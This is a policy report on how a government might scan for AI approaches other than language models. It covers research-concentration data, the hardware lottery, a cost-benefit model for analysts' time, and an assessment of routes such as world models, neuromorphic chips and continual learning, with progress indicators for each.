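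Klinger and colleagues found that diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. The pattern generally held when they changed the definition of an AI paper, used a different topic program, or drew the same number of papers from each year, though some versions showed a slight decline at the end. This is weaker than the word "narrowing" suggests. They also note that measures based on shares may underestimate the range of ideas in a growing field.

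Random samples of 1,000 papers from 2015 onwards also showed that research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. A second test, on 188 organisations, was less conclusive, because only five of its 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations were statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that company research is more influential. Papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers, and the ratio stayed at about two to one after adjustment for topic and year. Stanford, MIT and some other famous American universities were among the narrowest organisations in the data, though the estimates for single organisations are rough. An official who consults only the best-known laboratories may therefore hear from an unusually narrow part of the field.

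Research on language models then grew quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19 per cent of that year's total. In the same data, the number of other papers rose from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,000 in 2025, so anyone who wants to read everything outside language models now has nearly twice as much to read.

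The 19 per cent is probably too low, since a paper on computer vision can rely on a language model without using the phrase in its title. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) classified the papers at one of the five conferences, using a broader category that included related large models. Its percentages imply about 2,260 papers in that category, which would be 42 per cent of the 5,355 that ICLR (2026) reported accepting. This figure is also rough, because the blogger worked from titles.

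Other sciences show little sign of the same concentration. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much pairs of papers differed in their key phrases. It describes computer science as gathering around emerging areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Physics and mathematics showed no change. The health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of that effect. The papers' formats had converged more than their subjects. A careless study of AI papers could also mistake similar formats for similar subjects.

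Some fields of AI have shrunk in absolute terms. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared the number of papers on each topic in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. The five topics that declined fastest all belonged to general machine learning. They included classical statistical inference, the theory of fairness, and offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded data instead of by trial and error. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics concerned images and video, so language models are not the only subject drawing researchers away.

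Investors are also funding alternatives to language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes large investments in reinforcement learning and in world models, which learn from observation to predict the results of actions. Reporters and analysts will notice a billion-dollar world-model company without help from a horizon-scanning team. The claim that attention follows money therefore supports watching shrinking and unfunded fields much more than it supports watching every alternative to language models.

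### Whether experts share the same blind spots

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, here meaning systems that learn at least as effectively as people. Most AI researchers therefore seem to be aware of the dominant approach's limits.

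But someone can doubt language models without knowing what might replace them. A specialist in robot control who answered "very unlikely" may never have read a paper on brain-inspired chips. The question was also about scaling up, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI from a language model with better memory and more reinforcement learning.

Researchers from different subfields are also mixing more. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that the share of language-processing specialists' papers going to general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4 per cent to 31 per cent by 2025, while the share going to their own conferences fell from about 80 to 63 per cent. This should help ideas spread faster, but it also means that more papers face the same reviewers. Vision researchers' rejection of neural networks before 2012 showed how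 much damage one community's reviewers can do when they agree. An official can guard against this with little effort by asking a specialist from another subfield for a second opinion.

### Different chips and the hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Training them mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles instructions more or less in sequence and spends much of its time fetching data, whereas a graphics chip does many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

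Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, languages that suited the logical rules of symbolic AI and made neural networks awkward to program.

Hooker thinks the problem is getting worse. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Designers therefore build for methods that already have customers. She cites capsule networks, which aim to help vision systems recognise rotated objects and how parts fit together. These networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right.

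Neither example proves that a good idea lost. Capsule networks may simply have been worse, and Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Researchers can also influence what chip companies build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for planned chips before they are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to make the chips.

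If the hardware lottery holds back an approach to AI until a new kind of chip exists, that approach is unlikely to arrive suddenly, because somebody has to design the chip, find a factory to make it and sell it. Hooker puts the delay at 10 to 20 years for chips made from new materials. A government that follows the chip industry would have plenty of time to notice. Graphics chips surprised people because video-game players had already paid for their development, and millions were in use before most AI researchers wanted any.

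Current monitoring is therefore most likely to miss routes that need only a modest number of ordinary chips, like the ministry's imaginary training method. In *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) describe a future in which developers can generate more data but their algorithms cannot turn it into much better performance. They expect small systems to dominate in that case. An inspector who looks for enormous data centres would miss these systems.

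### Limits that language models have passed

Language models have often learned, within a few years, to do things that critics said they would never do. In 2020, the smaller versions of GPT-3 struggled with two-digit sums. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

Seven months later William Marcellino, who oversees AI tools at RAND, said in RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026) that language models learn the patterns in mathematical examples but can't "do" math, and that they will always fail as complexity rises. In the same interview he said that a model that can win gold in a mathematics competition may also claim that joining a video call puts a person in two places at once. His point about uneven ability is fair, but a government dealing with the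 consequences of AI cares whether the answers are right, and a prediction that they would be wrong would have badly misled it.

Other claims are too vague to check. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, suggested that neural networks may be "fundamentally incapable" of causal inference, or working out what causes what. Without an agreed test, a supporter and a critic can look at the same model and both conclude they were right. A scanning team should ask critics to name a task they expect language models to still fail in two years, and record the answer.

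This record is a reason to think a surprise from another field is less likely, since language models may develop the same capabilities first. It is weaker evidence that outside research doesn't matter, because developers overcame some of these limits by borrowing from it. Reasoning models, for example, depend on reinforcement learning.

### Absorption into the dominant approach

Ideas from outside language model research often end up in language models. In 1991 Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed a "mixture of experts", a neural network divided into parts, only some of which process each input. Google researchers applied it to very large language models in 2017, and DeepSeek used it in R1. In a similar example from Klinger and colleagues, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go combined neural networks with tree search, a much older technique for looking several moves ahead.

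A field can look dead when it has been absorbed into others. *Drift Inspector* (2026) analysed 4,488 papers from a leading language-processing conference between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, fell by 97 per cent. Counting papers could not show whether work on the declining tasks had stopped or moved elsewhere, but when the researchers searched the claims in individual papers, they found that it had thinned out and scattered into neighbouring topics.

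An idea that developers later absorb into language models is visible first in its original field. A ministry that waits for it to turn up in a finished model, as sceptics of broad scanning suggest, can still learn what has happened but loses that lead time. The absorption argument is more useful as advice on how to read research. When an analyst finds a promising paper on planning or memory, the useful question is usually whether somebody could combine it with a language model next year, rather than whether it will replace language models. Replacement is the better question for ideas that run badly on today's chips, because developers cannot easily add them to systems built for those chips.

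### Good and bad reasons for neglect

Most neglected fields are neglected because people tried them and got poor results. Klinger and colleagues concede that some of the diversity they measured may reflect inertia, or researchers who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods. They also warn that people in a neglected field know more about its quality than officials do and have an incentive to oversell it.

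Neglect can also arise when everyone behaves sensibly. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining an alternative. Each gains more from working on the dominant technology, even though all of them would benefit if somebody maintained the alternative. A young scientist who needs a job in three years cannot work on something that will take fifteen to produce a result. A field might therefore be empty because it is hopeless or because researchers could not build careers in it, and the number of people working in it is not enough to tell which.

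A scanning team can learn more from why a field was neglected than from the fact that it was. For example, a shortage of chips and labelled pictures had held back neural networks, but that shortage was over by 2010. A team could list abandoned approaches, note why people abandoned each one, and look again only when that reason no longer holds. This takes very little time, and it leaves out fields whose central idea failed a fair test.

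### Cheaper tests of untried ideas

Researchers often neglect an idea because testing it takes too much work. If AI systems can write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, researchers could try ideas that nobody had time for.

How much time an AI system saves depends on which step is slow. Suppose a group needs 20 weeks to try the ministry's training method at ten times the scale: 10 weeks to write the software, 6 to run the experiments and 4 to check the results. An AI system that cuts the programming to one week reduces the total to 11 weeks, a little over half. It would not shorten a three-year wait for a new chip. Ideas that run on existing chips and have a clear automatic score gain the most, and these tend to be closest to the dominant approach.

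Even a saving of that size could make a warning come too late. In the earlier example, a clear message reached the ministry 24 months after the first paper, and the rival's system appeared after 41 months. If every stage of the rival's work took 11 weeks instead of 20, the system would appear after about 23 months, before the message arrived.

The evidence so far does not show AI tools leading scientists towards neglected ideas. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.63 per cent. The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive already, and the study covers AI tools in general, so it is weak evidence about systems that run research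 by themselves. The flat results for physics and mathematics in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* suggest that any narrowing has been too small to show up across a whole field. Marcellino observes that language models tend to give whatever answer was dominant in their training data, which is a plausible mechanism for narrowing. An AI system asked for promising experiments may suggest what most researchers are already doing, unless its user asks for something else.

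Cheaper testing would probably shorten lead times, but mainly for ideas near the mainstream. It would also produce many more small positive results, and so more false alarms to check.

### Dividing an analyst's time

Suppose a ministry has one analyst-day to spare. A surprise from language models has a probability of 60 per cent over the next ten years, but so many people already watch them that one more day raises the chance of detecting it in time by only 0.05 percentage points. A surprise from one particular neglected route has a probability of 3 per cent, and because nobody is watching, a day there raises the chance of detection by a full point. If timely detection of either would avert a loss of £100 million, a day on language models is worth

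0.60 × 0.0005 × £100 million = £30,000

and a day on the other route is worth

0.03 × 0.01 × £100 million = £30,000.

The two days of reading are worth the same, although one surprise is 20 times as likely as the other. The numbers are invented, and nobody has good measurements of how much a day of reading improves detection. But the example shows why the decision about how widely to watch depends on more than how likely each surprise is.

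The result depends heavily on the 3 per cent estimate. If the true figure is 1 per cent, the day on the neglected route is worth £10,000 and the analyst should stay with language models. At 5 per cent, it is worth £50,000. The loss from a surprise may also differ between the two routes. If existing rules were useless against the neglected route and a surprise there cost three times as much as a result, 1 per cent would be enough to break even.

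Uncertainty about the 3 per cent does not by itself change the value of a day. If the ministry thinks 1 and 5 per cent are equally likely, the average is still 3 per cent and the day is still worth £30,000. But analysts can misjudge the value if they report the most likely figure instead of the average. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 16 per cent. Most analysts would report 1 per cent, but the average is 4 per cent, which makes a day on the neglected route worth £40,000.

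Uncertainty also gives the ministry a reason to find out more. Suppose again that 1 and 5 per cent are equally likely, and that the ministry has 21 days to spend. If each day adds as much as the one before, which is a generous assumption, the 21 days have an expected value of £630,000 wherever it spends them. If it instead uses the first day to interview specialists and learns which figure is right, it can spend the other 20 days on the neglected route if the answer is 5 per cent, at £50,000 a day, or on language models if it is 1 per cent, at £30,000 a day. Those 20 days have an expected value of £800,000. Real interviews would give a less certain answer, but even a partial one can be worth a day's work.

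This reasoning supports a short look at one neglected route much more than it supports watching all of them. If the 3 per cent is the combined probability for ten equally likely routes, each has a probability of only 0.3 per cent, and a day spent on one of them is worth £3,000. A day spent skimming all ten would match a day on language models only if it raised the chance of detection by a full percentage point on each route.

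## Which routes to watch and where each stands

A list of routes taken from the news mostly contains those investors already like. GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence*, from a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, offers a more careful list. It describes what researchers might achieve in 5, 10 and 25 years in four areas: the future of generative AI, world-modelling and embodied AI, AI for science, and AI foundations. It gives generative AI a lower score for "anticipation potential" because it is mature and well known, and warns against fixating on ever larger models.

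Even so, "AI for science" is a use of AI rather than a route, and almost any new idea would fit under "AI foundations". Brain-inspired chips and evolutionary search have no heading of their own, so an analyst could follow all four headings without looking for either field.

A ministry can find such gaps by writing down how developers build a language model today and asking what could replace each part. Five parts are enough:

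- The learning rule is the task that developers set a model in training, plus the method that adjusts its numbers. For most language models, these are text prediction and backpropagation. A much cheaper rule, like the ministry's imaginary training method, would weaken chip controls.
- The architecture is the layout of the network. Most language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that compares each piece of text with the earlier ones. A replacement could make long documents far cheaper to process.
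- The data source is mainly text and pictures from the internet. If recordings from factories and robots came to matter more, manufacturers would gain an advantage over software companies.
- The hardware is mainly graphics chips and similar processors. A different kind of chip might come from factories that export controls do not cover.
- Embodiment means giving the system a body. A capable robot would raise questions about manual jobs and product safety that a chatbot does not.

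The analyst then lists the proposed replacements, including unfunded ones, and asks what would follow if each worked at full scale. A route stays on the list if its success would undermine a policy or plan that the analyst can name. An architecture that made answers 10 per cent cheaper would not undermine any plan, so the analyst can drop it however many papers are published on it.

A route with a different name can still rely on much of the same technology as language models. Most of the world models described below, for example, use transformers, backpropagation and graphics chips, so chip controls would affect them much as they would affect language models.

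### World models and joint-embedding prediction

A world model predicts how a scene will change, including what will happen if a robot takes a particular action. Language models learn about the physical world mostly from descriptions and pictures, which makes them poor at controlling movement. A robot with a good world model can compare several movements before it makes one.

Some developers train world models to generate the future as video. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun introduced in 2022, predicts a summary of the future instead. A neural network called an encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the list for the next picture. In a film of a car passing a tree, a video generator has to draw every leaf, but a JEPA encoder can drop the leaves and keep the car's position. *World Models* (2026),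 a survey, presents the ability to leave out such detail as the approach's central claimed advantage. Leaving out detail also makes planning faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a JEPA model from Meta took about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, while a model that generated pictures took about 4 minutes.

The best evidence on how far JEPA can go comes from Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*. Their team at Meta trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. To set a task, a person supplies one picture of the finished result. The planner then searches for the sequence of actions that minimises

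| *z*predicted − *z*goal |

where *z*goal is the encoder's list of numbers for that picture and *z*predicted is the list that the model expects after those actions. It tries many random sequences, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and samples new ones around them. As the robot moves, the planner repeats the search from the new position.

Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error falls along a regular curve as training computation grows, as it does for language models. Their formula is

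*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*)

where *L* is the error, *C* is the number of operations used in training, *E* is a floor that no amount of computation removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They fitted it to models of up to 2 billion parameters. It then predicted the errors of the two larger models to within about 0.001, when the errors themselves were around 0.2.

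The largest models trained to predict two steps ahead were already close to the floor, so scaling them further would probably help little. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead lowered the floor, so it came from the training method rather than from JEPA as a whole.

In simulation, models could move an arm to a target after about 10^20 training operations, steer around an obstacle after about 10^21, and push an object towards a target after about 10^22. The largest training run used 9.5 × 10^22 operations, roughly a hundredth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

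On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67 per cent of attempts and lifted it in 50 per cent, but picked it up and put it in the right place in only 27 per cent. π0.5, a rival robot model built on a language model, scored 5, 0 and 53 per cent on the same three tasks. Neither system is close to working unsupervised in a home. Zholus and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly, because π0.5 received written instructions instead of a picture and, they suspect, its training data rarely included the word "lift".

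The main objection to JEPA is that its guarantees and successes come from simple, controlled settings. *GURU* (2026) cites proofs that one kind of JEPA model can recover the true variables behind its observations if the system's rules stay fixed and random disturbances simply add to its state. Those conditions may hold for a pendulum in a laboratory but probably not for a busy street.

World models are no longer neglected. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). Fei-Fei Li's World Labs had raised $1 billion a month earlier (Observer, *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round*, 2026). Li has since announced that World Labs will join the chip company AMD (Black Engineer, *From ImageNet to Spatial AI*).

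World Labs builds models that generate scenes, the method LeCun rejects. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that can turn a few photographs into a three-dimensional scene and simulate places for training robots. The company's tests are weak evidence that it leads its rivals. Diario TI's *World Labs presenta Atlas, un modelo de IA para generar y reconstruir* points out that in one test Atlas received the exact camera path, while its rivals received only a text description.

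AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding" (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). Counting companies or papers that use the term "world model" will therefore overestimate progress. A better indicator would be a robot that plans with a world model and completes pick-and-place tasks in 90 per cent of attempts, in rooms its developers have never seen.

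### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun told an audience in Paris on 16 September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”* (2026). His dissent deserves attention because he kept working on neural networks when most of the field had abandoned them, but he also heads a company whose value depends partly on investors agreeing with him.

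LeCun's first argument that text alone can never produce human-level AI is that a young child takes in more data through the eyes than a large language model gets from text. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion pieces of text at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes.

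The comparison counts bytes, but most of the visual data a child receives is repetitive, since one moment usually looks much like the next. Children born blind also grow up intelligent without any of it. RoboJEPA was trained on about as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and its encoder comes from a family of models that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It still failed at almost three quarters of its pick-and-place attempts. More video is evidently not enough, though LeCun could reply that children learn far more from each hour and that AI needs better ways of learning. Developers also train many language models on images and sound, so the limits of text do not determine what those systems can do.

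In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun also said that generating the next item works for language because words are discrete, but fails for continuous, noisy data such as video. He added that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions. That is too strong in general, since they can often correctly predict what will happen if a programmer deletes a file. The claim is much more plausible for physical movement, and he is right that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

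The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun saying that language models are getting very good at writing code. This concession matters to a government because an AI system could upset its plans for cyber security or office jobs without reaching human-level intelligence.

Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*, reports a newer claim. In a paper posted on 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. Much depends on how they measured this. Training both kinds of model on the same recordings and having them control the same robot on the same tasks would settle most of the argument.

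### Neurosymbolic systems and program synthesis

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules. Usually the network produces an answer and the program checks it. Program synthesis is a related method in which the computer searches for a short program that fits some examples. If the examples show 3 becoming 7 and 5 becoming 11, it might find "double the number and add one", which gives the correct answer for any number.

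Both methods address language models' tendency to give wrong answers confidently. The American company Harmonic built Aristotle, which combines a language model with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Aristotle solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as many as the OpenAI and Google DeepMind models, which wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The symbolic part therefore did not raise the score, but it removed the need to rely on human markers to find mistakes.

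Harmonic raised $120 million in November 2025, and the American defence research agency DARPA also funds neurosymbolic research. Most of this money supports systems that contain a language model, and program synthesis without one gets much less.

Symbolic AI still faces the old objection that somebody has to express the problem in symbols. Cyc's developers spent decades doing this for everyday knowledge. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it cannot check whether the theorem matches the question the user meant to ask. Mathematics and software suit the method because their rules already exist in a form that computers can check.

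The indicator to watch is therefore success outside those fields, rather than another gold medal in mathematics, which would add little evidence. For example, a language model with the rules might make half as many mistakes on new questions about tax law as the same model without them.

### Spiking networks and brain-inspired chips

In an ordinary neural network, every unit passes a number to the next layer each time the network runs. The units in a spiking network stay silent until they have received enough input, then send a brief pulse. In a common version, a unit's charge *V* changes at each step according to

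new *V* = *λ* × old *V* + input

and the unit fires and resets when *V* reaches a threshold. If *λ* is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the input is always 0.5, the charge goes from 0.5 to 0.95 to 1.355, so the unit fires on the third step. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, use very little power while units are silent. They also keep memory next to the circuits that do the calculating, so they spend less energy moving data around.

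These chips could reduce how much electricity AI needs. In 2025, Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to run on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small graphics chip meant for portable devices, and used half as much energy.

Spiking networks are also hard to train. Backpropagation relies on calculating how a small change in a connection would alter the output, but a unit either fires or does not, so a small change usually makes no difference. Researchers get round this by treating the pulse as a smooth curve during training. Critics add that ordinary chips improve every year, so a specialised chip has to beat the graphics chips on sale when it is ready.

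Governments and Intel paid for most of the early work on neuromorphic computing, and the Human Brain Project supported two large machines. Private investors have recently started funding it too. Unconventional AI, an American company that wants to build computers with the energy efficiency of a brain, raised $475 million in December 2025.

Far less money goes to changing the learning rule itself. Brains probably do not use backpropagation. One alternative is predictive coding, in which each layer adjusts itself using only the difference between its own activity and what a neighbouring layer predicted. In *μPC*, Innocenti and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers this way, but only on simple image-classification tasks.

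This route needs two indicators. The one for chips would be an independent test in which a neuromorphic chip runs a model with several billion parameters as accurately as a graphics chip of the same year, while using less energy. The one for learning rules would be a language model trained without backpropagation that matches an ordinary one of the same size.

### Robots that learn from experience

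In embodied learning, a system learns partly by acting in the physical world and observing the result. Most leading robot models start as language models that also take in pictures. Developers then train them on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, until they produce movements as well as words. The newest systems also learn from their own attempts, which should help with practical skills that can't be learned from text.

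In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learned from a robot's attempts at tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. A person stepped in to correct serious mistakes. A second model estimated whether each movement had brought the task closer to completion, and further training favoured the movements that had. On some of the hardest tasks, the robot then completed more than twice as much work in the same time.

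Investors like this route. Physical Intelligence raised $600 million in 2025, and Figure, which builds humanoid robots, raised more than $1 billion. News Anyway's *Fei-Fei Li Reveals World Labs 'Tiger Mom' Style as Startup Scales Fast* (2026) reports that funding for physical AI models grew from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $6.9 billion in 2025, according to the research company CB Insights. The site took that figure from another newspaper, so it is only a rough guide.

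Collecting experience is the hardest problem, because physical robots can practice only in real time and practice may break them. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public collections and still had only 6,692 hours of recordings in which the robot's actions were known. Simulation is faster, but cloth, liquids and worn-out hinges are hard to simulate accurately.

A useful indicator of progress in robotics is how much human help a robot needs to learn a new job in an unfamiliar building. If that fell from weeks to an afternoon across several kinds of work, labour planners would need to act quickly. Videos of impressive feats are poor evidence because viewers cannot see how many attempts failed or whether someone was controlling the robot remotely.

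### Continual learning

Developers normally stop updating a language model's parameters before they release it. The model can use documents and notes from earlier conversations, but it does not learn skills from its work as a new employee would. Continual learning would let the model keep updating its parameters after release.

Training a model on new material tends to overwrite what it already knows. Lin and colleagues at Meta measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions it could previously answer. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training but by only 11 per cent with their method, which taught it as many new facts. Their method gave the model a large store of memory slots and, for each new fact, changed only the slots that the fact used much more than ordinary text did.

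Small experiments on new facts do not show that a model could learn a profession. Some researchers doubt that continual learning is necessary, because a model that can read a million words of notes may do almost as well without changing. Notes also have a practical advantage, since a user can read them and delete mistakes.

Large companies, including Google and Meta, pay for much of the research. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who helped win the 2012 ImageNet contest, described a system that would learn jobs after its release, as a bright teenager might. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by then. Laboratories do not publish how much they spend on the problem, so outsiders can easily mistake it for a neglected field.

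A model that learned from millions of users would cause immediate trouble for regulators, because it could be quite different a month after its safety test. Analysts should look for a model that works for a month, improves at tasks it had never met before, and loses no more than 1 per cent on a fixed set of older tests. It should also beat an identical model that only takes notes.

### Evolutionary and open-ended search

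Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, changes them, and starts the next round from the best ones. It can find designs that no person would have thought of, which may help with language models' tendency to repeat familiar ideas. Open-ended search drops the fixed goal. The system also invents new problems and keeps results that are interestingly different, even when they are not yet useful.

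Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to write changes to a program, then runs and scores each new version automatically. The researchers tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

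In 2025, researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia applied the same idea to AI itself. They built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant that rewrites its own code. It kept old versions that scored badly in case they led to better ones later. Its success rate at fixing a set of real software faults rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The underlying language model did not change, so all of the improvement came from changes to the tools and instructions around it.

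AlphaEvolve depends on a fast automatic score, and most of the important questions do not have one. For example, nobody can test ten thousand versions of a school curriculum overnight. Open-ended search does not need a single score, but it does need some way to recognise interesting results, and early systems tended to stop producing them.

Google can easily afford this research, and Sakana AI raised about $135 million in November 2025. Small academic groups still do most of the work on open-ended search without language models, including simulated ecosystems in which programs compete and evolve. Real progress would be a system that chooses its own problems and keeps producing results for months that outside specialists judge useful.

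### Alternatives to the transformer

A transformer compares each piece of text with the earlier ones, so the work grows much faster than the text. 1,000 pieces make about 500,000 pairs, but 100,000 pieces make about 5 billion. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. At each step they calculate

*h*new = *A* × *h*old + *B* × *x*

where *x* is the new piece of text, *h* is the summary, and *A* and *B* are tables of numbers that determine what to keep and what to add. Reading twice as much text then takes only twice as much work.

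A state-space model's fixed-size summary must leave things out. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues showed that transformers are much better than state-space models at copying a long passage exactly. Developers have responded by mixing the two designs. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2, released in August 2025, replaced most of the comparison layers with state-space layers and kept a few for exact recall. It produced long answers up to six times as fast as a transformer of similar size and was about as accurate.

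Diffusion language models start with blanks or random text and refine the whole passage together, so they can produce many words at once. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote 1,479 pieces of text a second in May 2025. It matched a small conventional Google model on several programming tests but scored 40 per cent on difficult science questions, compared with 57 per cent for the conventional model.

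Inception, an American company that sells diffusion language models, has generated more than 1,000 tokens a second on ordinary Nvidia chips. This weakens the worry that today's hardware is holding text diffusion back. Inception raised $50 million in 2025, and Liquid AI, which develops other compact designs, raised $250 million in 2024.

Most of these designs would provide existing abilities with less computing power rather than add new ones. That would still matter if it let strong models run on laptops instead of in data centres, because governments would have much less control over them there. The indicator is a model without any transformer layers that matches the leading language models of its year, including on exact recall from long documents.

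### Rivals, additions and neglected routes

Very few of these routes are pure rivals to language models. Neurosymbolic provers, evolutionary search and most robot models already contain a language model, and several language models now include state-space layers. Continual learning would mainly improve language models. Neuromorphic chips compete with graphics chips, but their makers are also trying to run language models on them.

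World models are the hardest to place. AMI presents them as a replacement for language models, but other researchers are combining the two. In *LaLa-World* (2026), a language model writes possible plans, a world model scores the predicted results, and the language model revises its plans. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) lists robot systems that combine JEPA with models trained on pictures and text, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes another that adds JEPA features to an existing robot model. *GURU* treats its own JEPA model as one bounded component of a larger system. LeCun could therefore be right that language models need world models but wrong that world models will replace them.

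Four lines of work still look neglected, judging by the funding that companies have announced: learning rules that don't use backpropagation, training methods designed for spiking networks, program synthesis without a language model, and open-ended search without a language model. Each is neglected for a good reason, usually that the standard method gives better results on today's chips. That reason may weaken for the first two if companies such as Unconventional AI succeed, because they could then sell chips on which local learning rules run well. An analyst who follows the development of these well-funded chips would know when to look again at those two lines of work.

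| Route | Part it changes | Weakness of language models it addresses | Result from 2025 or 2026 | Main objection | Money and relation to language models | Indicator of real progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World models and JEPA | Learning rule, data | Poor control of physical movement | RoboJEPA: 67% at grasping, 27% at pick-and-place | Works best in tidy settings | Very well funded; rival at AMI, merging elsewhere | 90% success at pick-and-place in unfamiliar rooms |
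| Neurosymbolic systems and program synthesis | Architecture | Confident mistakes | Aristotle: five of six olympiad problems, with checked proofs | Most of life has no ready-made rules | Well funded in mathematics; mostly merging | Half as many errors in a field such as tax law |
| Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips | Hardware, learning rule | High energy use | Small language model up to 3 times as fast on half the energy | Hard to train; ordinary chips keep improving | Chips newly funded, learning rules neglected; partly rival | Lower energy than a same-year graphics chip on a large model; equal results without backpropagation |
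| Robots that learn from experience | Embodiment, data | Lack of practical skills | π*0.6: more than double the work on some hard tasks | Experience is slow and costly to collect | Very well funded; merging | New job learned in an afternoon in an unfamiliar building |
| Continual learning | Learning rule | No lasting skills from use | Loss of old knowledge cut from 89% to 11% | Notes may do almost as well | Funded inside large laboratories; an addition | A month of learning with at most 1% lost on old tests |
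| Evolutionary and open-ended search | Learning rule | Repetition of familiar ideas | AlphaEvolve: better answers to about 20% of 50 problems | Needs an automatic score | Funded when joined to language models, otherwise neglected | Months of useful results on problems the system chose |
| Alternatives to the transformer | Architecture | Cost of long texts; slow writing | Nemotron Nano 2: up to 6 times as fast | Fixed summaries lose details | Moderately funded; mostly merging | Equal to the leading models without transformer layers |

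## Scanning papers, patents and grants for small, fast-growing fields

To find routes that nobody has thought to list, an analyst can use a computer to sort millions of documents into topics and pick out the fastest-growing ones. This method, called bibliometric scanning, appeals to governments because it covers every field at once and does not depend on which experts an official knows.

### From documents to a list of topics

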